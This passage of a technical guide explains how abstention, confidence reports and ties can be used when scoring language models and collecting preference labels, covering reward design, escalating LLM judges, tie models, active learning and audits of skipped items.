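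*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how accuracy scores can favor the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors because it often abstained. GPT-5-mini did better when the questions included an explanation of how errors would be scored.

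The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of the time. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

Test scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, training methods and models. More direct evidence that scoring affects abstention comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero when abstentions and wrong answers received the same score, but remained at a meaningful level when abstaining scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

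### Training a judge that can abstain

The incentive to guess is stronger for a model trained to judge pairs, because a random choice between two answers is right half the time. If the developer gives one point for agreeing with the human choice and nothing for abstaining, a blind guess earns half a point on average. If the developer also deducts a point for each error, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, which at least one of the two answers always meets, so the judge never gains by abstaining. Abstaining can improve the judge's score only if the penalty for an error exceeds the reward for a right answer.

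Errors in the human labels can make the judge abstain more often. Suppose 80% of the labels are correct and the rest are forced guesses that happened to be wrong. With a penalty of 3, the judge should answer only if it has a 75% chance of matching the label, which requires being about 92% sure which answer is better. Its abstentions would then partly reflect the raters' mistakes rather than its own doubts. A developer who wants the judge to answer whenever it is at least 75% sure which answer is better should set the penalty at about 1.9, because a judge that is 75% sure matches these labels 65% of the time.

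Reward models also have to score a correct abstention above a confident invention, or they will train other models to guess. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models and several specialist reward models on choosing the better of two responses based on supplied documents. In some cases, the documents didn't contain the answer and the better response was to decline. Overall, the models did only slightly better than chance.

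The researchers then trained some of the models on pairs in which declining was the preferred response whenever evidence was missing. The model they examined most closely improved most at recognizing correct refusals. They also built legal pairs from 100 questions on Australian criminal law, each with three sets of documents that contained the relevant passage and three that didn't. The best training mixture raised accuracy on these pairs by up to 25.6 percentage points. Length again affected the results, which improved when the researchers balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

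Too high a reward for abstention can also make models abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable score, a, for "I don't know". Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2, so raising a from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 50% to 75%. Moderate values of a reduced wrong answers considerably without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

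*KARL* (2026) found that fixed scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can make a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. A model that is right 20% of the time loses 0.6 points per answer on average, so it scores better by abstaining. Once all its responses to a question are abstentions, they all score the same, and training has no better response to reinforce, even if the model could have learned the answer. A model that judges pairs is less exposed to this problem at first, because guessing averages 0 points, the same as abstaining, when an error loses 1 point. But if an error loses 3 points, a new judge that is right 60% of the time would lose 0.6 points per answer on average. It may therefore be safer to train the judge to choose well before raising the penalty.

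*TruthRL* also gave abstentions 0 and errors −1, yet reported useful levels of abstention. The results may differ because the models started with different accuracy. The threshold is the same, but a weaker model falls below it on more questions.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward while training models that search for information. It estimates the chance p of a right answer to each question and sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p, so the reward is higher for harder questions. It also calculates an expected abstention rate for each batch of questions and reduces the reward when the model departs from that rate. If the estimated chance of success averages 70%, for example, the expected rate is 30%. This acts as an abstention penalty that applies only when needed, but it depends on good estimates of the model's abilities.

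*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents the risk of collapse as a general limit on Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Even if a penalty makes abstention the right choice for a model that correctly estimates its own accuracy, it can be a poor way to train a model that is still learning. The paper's remedy resembles an earlier method that rewards correct answers and also scores the model's stated confidence. The confidence score, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so a model does best on it by reporting its true chance of being right. Developers who train a judge this way can then apply Chow's rule to its stated confidence and change the threshold without retraining.

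## Ways to collect judgments that make use of abstentions

A designer can limit both the noise from forced answers and the gaps from abstentions by asking raters for slightly more than an answer, or by following up when they abstain.

| Design | What it repairs | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an answer and a confidence level | Guesses no longer look like informed answers | An extra question on every item | Raters know how sure they are and say so honestly |
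| Record ties and "cannot tell" separately | Equal pairs stay in the training data | A training formula with a third outcome | Raters use each option as intended |
| Pass abstentions to another judge | Some of the gaps get filled | Human labels to set the threshold, and stronger judges | New items resemble those used to set the threshold |
| Learn from the pattern of abstentions | Abstentions help to locate a dividing line | Many questions about similar items | Raters abstain more often near the line |
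| Have experts check a random sample | Estimates cover the skipped items | Expert time | Experts can judge what the raters could not |

### An answer with a confidence level

Suppose three raters have to answer and say how sure they are. One is confident and right 90% of the time, and the other two are doubtful and right 60% of the time. A majority vote on their answers alone is right 79% of the time. If the log also records their confidence, the designer can weight votes by accuracy, as described earlier. The confident rater's vote then outweighs the other two combined, and accuracy rises to 90%.

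Free abstention would do equally well on that item. The confidence report does better when all three raters are doubtful. With free abstention they would all abstain and the item would have no label, whereas the majority of their answers is right 65% of the time, and the designer knows from their reported confidence not to trust it much.

Raters use confidence scales differently, so one person's "fairly sure" may mean 60% and another's 90%. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) found that labels based on annotators' confidence significantly improved a classifier, and proposed using agreement between annotators to align their scales. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews studies in which annotators' reported confidence was usually reliable, although unskilled annotators tended to overestimate their ability. This overconfidence gives the weakest raters too much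 weight. The designer can correct for it by including enough gold questions to measure how often each rater is right at each confidence level.

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) asked annotators for probabilities and found that training a good image classifier then took far fewer annotators. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, avoided asking for probabilities because people estimate them poorly. They showed 480 people images of handwritten digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. If someone chose "yes" for 4 and "unsure" for 9, one version of the label counted "unsure" as half a "yes", so the label was two thirds 4 and one third 9.

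On images that people disagreed about, these labels made three small neural networks 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than majority-vote labels did. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the improvement in the networks' confidence estimates more valuable. The experiment gives little evidence that the "unsure" button itself helped, because counting "unsure" as a full "yes" did worse in one network and slightly better in the other two. Much of the benefit may have come from keeping every annotator's choices instead of only the majority's.

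In *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, Li and Varshney (2017) use theory and simulations to argue that coarse confidence reports add nothing once honest workers can skip questions. But their rule weights workers by how many questions they answer, and uses the reports only to estimate the crowd's average accuracy, which gold questions estimated better. Their analysis therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from giving a doubtful answer less weight than a confident one, as in the example with three raters.

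Confidence can enter reward-model training in two ways, and they treat ignorance very differently. One is to use it as a target. For a rater who is 70% sure that A is better, the loss becomes

loss = −0.7·log σ(d) − 0.3·log σ(−d)

where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest at d = 0.85, the difference at which the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 70% chance of winning. The other way is to keep the usual loss and multiply it by a weight that depends on confidence.

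A rater who knows no pharmacology might be 50% sure which of two medical answers is better. If that confidence is used as a target, it pulls the two scores together, as if the answers were equally good. If it is used to weight the judgment, 50% counts as no confidence and the judgment has no effect. A target therefore suits doubt about the pair, such as when an expert finds the answers close, and a weight suits doubt about the rater. A single confidence question doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of doubt.

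*ResponseRank* tried using agreement among annotators as a target and concluded that such soft labels are hard to use effectively, even when the agreement scores are clean.

Developers who record confidence with each label can also discard doubtful labels later. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a very small language model to label preference pairs for training a larger one. The larger model's gold reward accuracy averaged 70.0% when trained on the most confident 30% of the labels, 66.7% with all of them and 65.7% with human labels. Discarding 70% of the pairs may leave harder topics poorly covered, but a developer who has saved the discarded labels can check for this and restore some of them.

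### Ties and "cannot tell" as separate answers

A tie is different from both "cannot tell" and disagreement between raters. Ten ties and a 5–5 split both average to an even result, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) explains that ties show shared indifference, while a split can reveal a conflict of values.

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie, but P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold, α. In their model, the chances of a win for each answer are:

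P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

The rest of the probability goes to a tie. When α is zero, ties disappear and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The table uses an α of 1.1, at which two equally good answers tie half the time. Its last column shows the difference that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn if raters had to choose and tossed a coin on every tie.

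| True difference in score | A wins | Tie | B wins | Difference learned from forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 44% | 44% | 13% | 0.65 |
| 2.2 | 75% | 21% | 4% | 1.79 |

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) derive the formula behind the last column. As with the random guesses discussed earlier, the differences shrink but the order stays the same. Here the differences shrink proportionally most for close pairs. They recommend adding a tie option and using the extended model, which did better than the ordinary one in their experiments, but language models supplied the ties in those experiments because few human datasets contain any.

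In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the Rao-Kupper formula in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each of about 16,000 Chinese texts, a model wrote 32 English translations, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The researchers checked whether the trained models could tell clear pairs from tied ones in new texts.

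| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Tied pairs recognized | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, with ties labeled as narrow wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper version, with ties labeled as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, which supports the common practice of discarding ties. With the Rao-Kupper version, translations were about as good as after training on clear pairs alone, and the model stayed closer to its starting point. The model trained only on clear pairs also gave tied translations very different scores, even though they were about equally good. The typical spread was 13 points, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version.

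Ties can also counteract a model's bias toward features such as length. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred answer, change such a feature without changing the substance, and train the model on the two versions as a tie. If the model scores the longer version higher, training pulls the scores together, but a tie whose scores are already equal has no effect. The researchers therefore choose the ties on which the current model's scores differ most, and these reduce the bias about as much as a larger random selection of ties.

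This method would do harm if raters used "tie" to mean "cannot tell". Suppose one of two answers gives a dangerous dose, the model scores the correct answer much higher, and raters who can't spot the mistake press "tie". The method would select this pair first and train the model to ignore the difference. A developer should train on ties only if the form also has a "cannot tell" option, and preferably after checking some of the ties.

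An overall tie can also hide real differences. *EditReward* (2025), a study of image editing, found that in a tied pair, one image sometimes followed the instructions better while the other looked better. It turned each such tie into two training examples with opposite winners. For a model with a single score, opposite labels have much the same effect as a tie, so keeping this information requires asking about each quality separately.

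Using ties does not consistently help. In *RENEW* (2026), which trained models of simulated puzzles, including ties sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt slightly. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tested a different extension, by Roger Davidson, and found that it fitted the data worse than simple methods such as giving each side half a win. Before adopting a tie model, a developer should compare it with the half-win method.

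### Passing abstentions to another judge

When a judge abstains, the item can go to a better-qualified judge. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built such a system with three AI judges, ordered from cheapest to most expensive as Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The cheapest judge sees each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to the next judge, and if GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

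The judges' own probabilities were too high, so Jung and colleagues instead prompt a judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and average the results. If these "simulated annotators" disagree, confidence is low. On one test, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 22 percentage points to about 10.

To set the threshold for a judge, the developer collects human labels for about 500 pairs and decides how much disagreement to tolerate, for example 15%. The procedure starts with a high threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. Each step measures how often the judge disagrees with the human labels on pairs above the threshold, then calculates an upper limit on the disagreement rate that allows for chance variation in the sample. The procedure stops before that limit exceeds 15%.

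Suppose that at one threshold the judge is confident about 200 of the 500 pairs and disagrees with people on 22 of them, or 11%. The upper limit on the disagreement rate, at 90% confidence, is about 14.4%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge is confident about 300 pairs and disagrees on 39, or 13%. That rate is below the target, but its upper limit is 15.8%, so the threshold fails and the developer keeps the last one that passed.

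Jung and colleagues tested the system on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, using 1,000 random divisions of the data and a target of 85% agreement. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen without a safety margin, reached the target in only 54% of runs.

| System | Target | Agreement with people | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 85% | 78.5% | 100% | 0% |
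| Three judges | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Three judges | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

For at least 90% of possible calibration samples, the system is guaranteed to agree with people at the target rate or better on the pairs it judges. That rate is an average across pairs, so agreement can be much lower on one topic than on another. The rate measures agreement with human labels, and the Chatbot Arena data had only one per pair. If those labels include forced guesses, the system inherits their errors.

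The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating the system on answers from some chatbots and having it judge answers from others. It still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. Switching from everyday questions to medical ones would be a harder test.

The guarantee doesn't cover the pairs on which the system abstains, which were 37% of the total at the 85% target. If GPT-4 agreed with people on the judged pairs as often as the system did, it would agree with them on only about 66% of the remaining pairs. Leaving out the remaining pairs can distort a comparison between chatbots. For example, a chatbot that wins 70% of the judged pairs but only half of the others has a win rate of 63% across all pairs.

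Jung and colleagues asked three to five people to label some of the pairs. On average, 90% chose the more popular answer when the system had judged the pair, compared with 82% when it had abstained. The 82% reflects less agreement than it seems to, because three to five people choosing at random would average between 69% and 75%. Many of the pairs on which the system abstained are probably matters of taste that a stronger judge can't settle either, so the last step should allow a tie or a recorded disagreement.

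Newer systems are designed to judge more pairs or get more information from doubtful ones. *SCOPE* (2026) measures uncertainty over both orders of the answers, so that position bias isn't mistaken for confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends doubtful items to a second evaluation method before abstaining. It judged more items than a system that could only abstain, and its error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, and picks one only when it can certify the choice. A shortlist of two out of eight answers saves a human reviewer most of the reading. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) extends the approach to several judges of open-ended conversation. These systems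 limit errors on accepted verdicts, but a person still has to judge the unresolved items.

### Finding the line where raters hesitate

Sometimes a developer needs a dividing line between categories more than a judgment on each item. In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which items to ask about next, usually to find such a line with few questions. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) shows that abstentions can reveal where the line is, even when the labels are no more accurate than coin tosses.

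Suppose a developer wants to know at what length raters start to find an answer too long. The true line is at 350 words, and the search covers 0 to 800. The algorithm asks about answers of 200, 400 and 600 words, which divide the range into quarters. Raters abstain more often the closer an answer is to the line:

1. Raters abstain more often at 400 words than at 600, so the line must be closer to 400. The algorithm discards everything above 600.
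2. The range is now 0 to 600, and the new test points are 150, 300 and 450. Raters abstain more often at 300 than at 150, so the algorithm discards everything below 150.
3. The range is now 150 to 600. The next comparison removes everything above about 488.

Each step keeps three quarters of the range, so after 16 steps the range is 8 words wide. At each step, the algorithm collects responses until a difference is too large to be chance. It also compares the "too long" and "not too long" labels, and uses whichever evidence becomes clear first.

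Labels near the line are scarce and unreliable, so finding the line from them takes many questions. Suppose that the chance of getting an answer, and how much more accurate than chance the answers are, both shrink in proportion to the distance from the line. An earlier algorithm that relied on labels would then need about 1,000 times as many questions to find the line ten times as precisely. Yan and colleagues' algorithm, which uses abstentions, needs only about 10 times as many. If raters had to answer and tossed a coin whenever they would have abstained, about 10,000 times as many would be needed under the same theory.

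The method fails if the abstention rate is flat around the line. If raters abstain 68% of the time at every length from 200 to 400 words, the algorithm can't use abstentions to locate the line within that range and has to rely on labels. It could be worse if raters abstain for another reason, such as not wanting to read 700-word answers, because the search may then settle in the wrong place. The algorithm also needs new responses at each point, so the developer has to ask many raters about similar answers.

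Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019) got less encouraging results in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*. Their algorithms learned to sort online messages by topic from 300 questions to a simulated labeler, while also estimating which messages the labeler would skip. Each skip used up a question, and skipped messages were never labeled later. When the labeler abstained on hard messages, the algorithms beat the alternatives only if 20% to 40% of messages were skipped. Outside that range, they did little better than choosing messages at random.

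Both results make sense, because the algorithms use abstentions differently. Nguyen and colleagues designed theirs on the assumption that whether the labeler skips a message is unrelated to its topic. Their algorithms therefore treat an abstention as a reason to avoid asking about similar messages, but not as evidence that the dividing line is near. This works better when the assumption is true. When the labeler skipped messages unrelated to the task, the algorithms did consistently better than the alternatives once more than 40% were skipped.

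The algorithms also did very well on hard messages when they started with a good estimate of what the labeler would skip. A platform that has logged its raters' past abstentions could supply this estimate. Without such records, the algorithms use much of their budget to learn what the raters will skip.

Another option is to stop collecting labels for items that are too close to call. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022), the trained classifier abstains when both labels are about equally likely, so the algorithm needs no further labels for those items. This can save a very large number of labels if the developer can accept a system that sometimes gives no answer.

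### Checking a random sample of abstentions

The most direct way to learn about skipped items is to have experts judge some of them or to give ordinary raters more time. In the earlier example, raters judged 850 of 1,000 outputs, found 50 faults, and skipped the other 150 outputs. The true fault rate across all 1,000 was 10%.

Suppose experts check 30 of the 150 skipped outputs, chosen at random, and find 10 faults. At that rate, there would be about 50 faults among all 150. Adding the 50 that raters found gives 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

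A different 30 outputs might have contained 7 faults or 13, so the estimate has a margin of error. The usual formula for the standard error of the number of faults among the skipped outputs is

150 × √( (1/3 × 2/3) / 30 × (150 − 30) / (150 − 1) ) ≈ 11.6

The second fraction accounts for the experts having checked a fifth of all the skipped outputs. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 23 faults, so the overall rate is probably between 7.7% and 12.3%. This range is still wide, but without an audit the developer could say only that the rate was between 5% and 20%.

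To bring the margin down to 1 percentage point, experts would have to check about 85 of the 150 skipped outputs. At $1.50 per review, that costs about $128, compared with $45 for 30 outputs and $225 for all 150. If the 1,000 outputs are a sample of everything the model writes, the margin with 30 checks is about 2.9 points instead of 2.3, and checking all 150 would still leave a margin of 1.9 points.

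Even if the experts found no faults in the 30 outputs they audited, a dozen of the 150 could still be faulty.

The sample has to be random. If experts pick the outputs that look most suspicious, they will find more faults, but the developer can't apply their fault rate to the rest. The experts also have to be able to judge what the raters couldn't. If they find faults in 10 of the 30 outputs and can't decide on 3 others, the central estimate becomes a range from 10% to 11.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

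The same audit can show whether forced answers would have been useful. The developer asks the original raters for a best guess on the 30 outputs and compares their guesses with the experts' verdicts. If 20 are right, the raters' accuracy is 67%, with a margin of about 17 points. That margin is too wide to distinguish the 50% accuracy expected from chance from the 58% or so that forced answers needed in the earlier example of a large panel. Showing that 58% accuracy is better than chance would take at least 150 guesses, so the developer would have to combine several audits.

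For training, each expert label can count five times, because it represents five skipped outputs. This keeps the right proportion of the skipped kinds of output in the data. However, the repetition adds no information, and any expert mistake also counts five times.

Experts can't settle matters of taste. If a rater abstained because both answers seemed reasonable, the developer can instead give that rater more context, such as who is asking the question and why, and ask again. If the rater still has no preference, the developer should keep the abstention.
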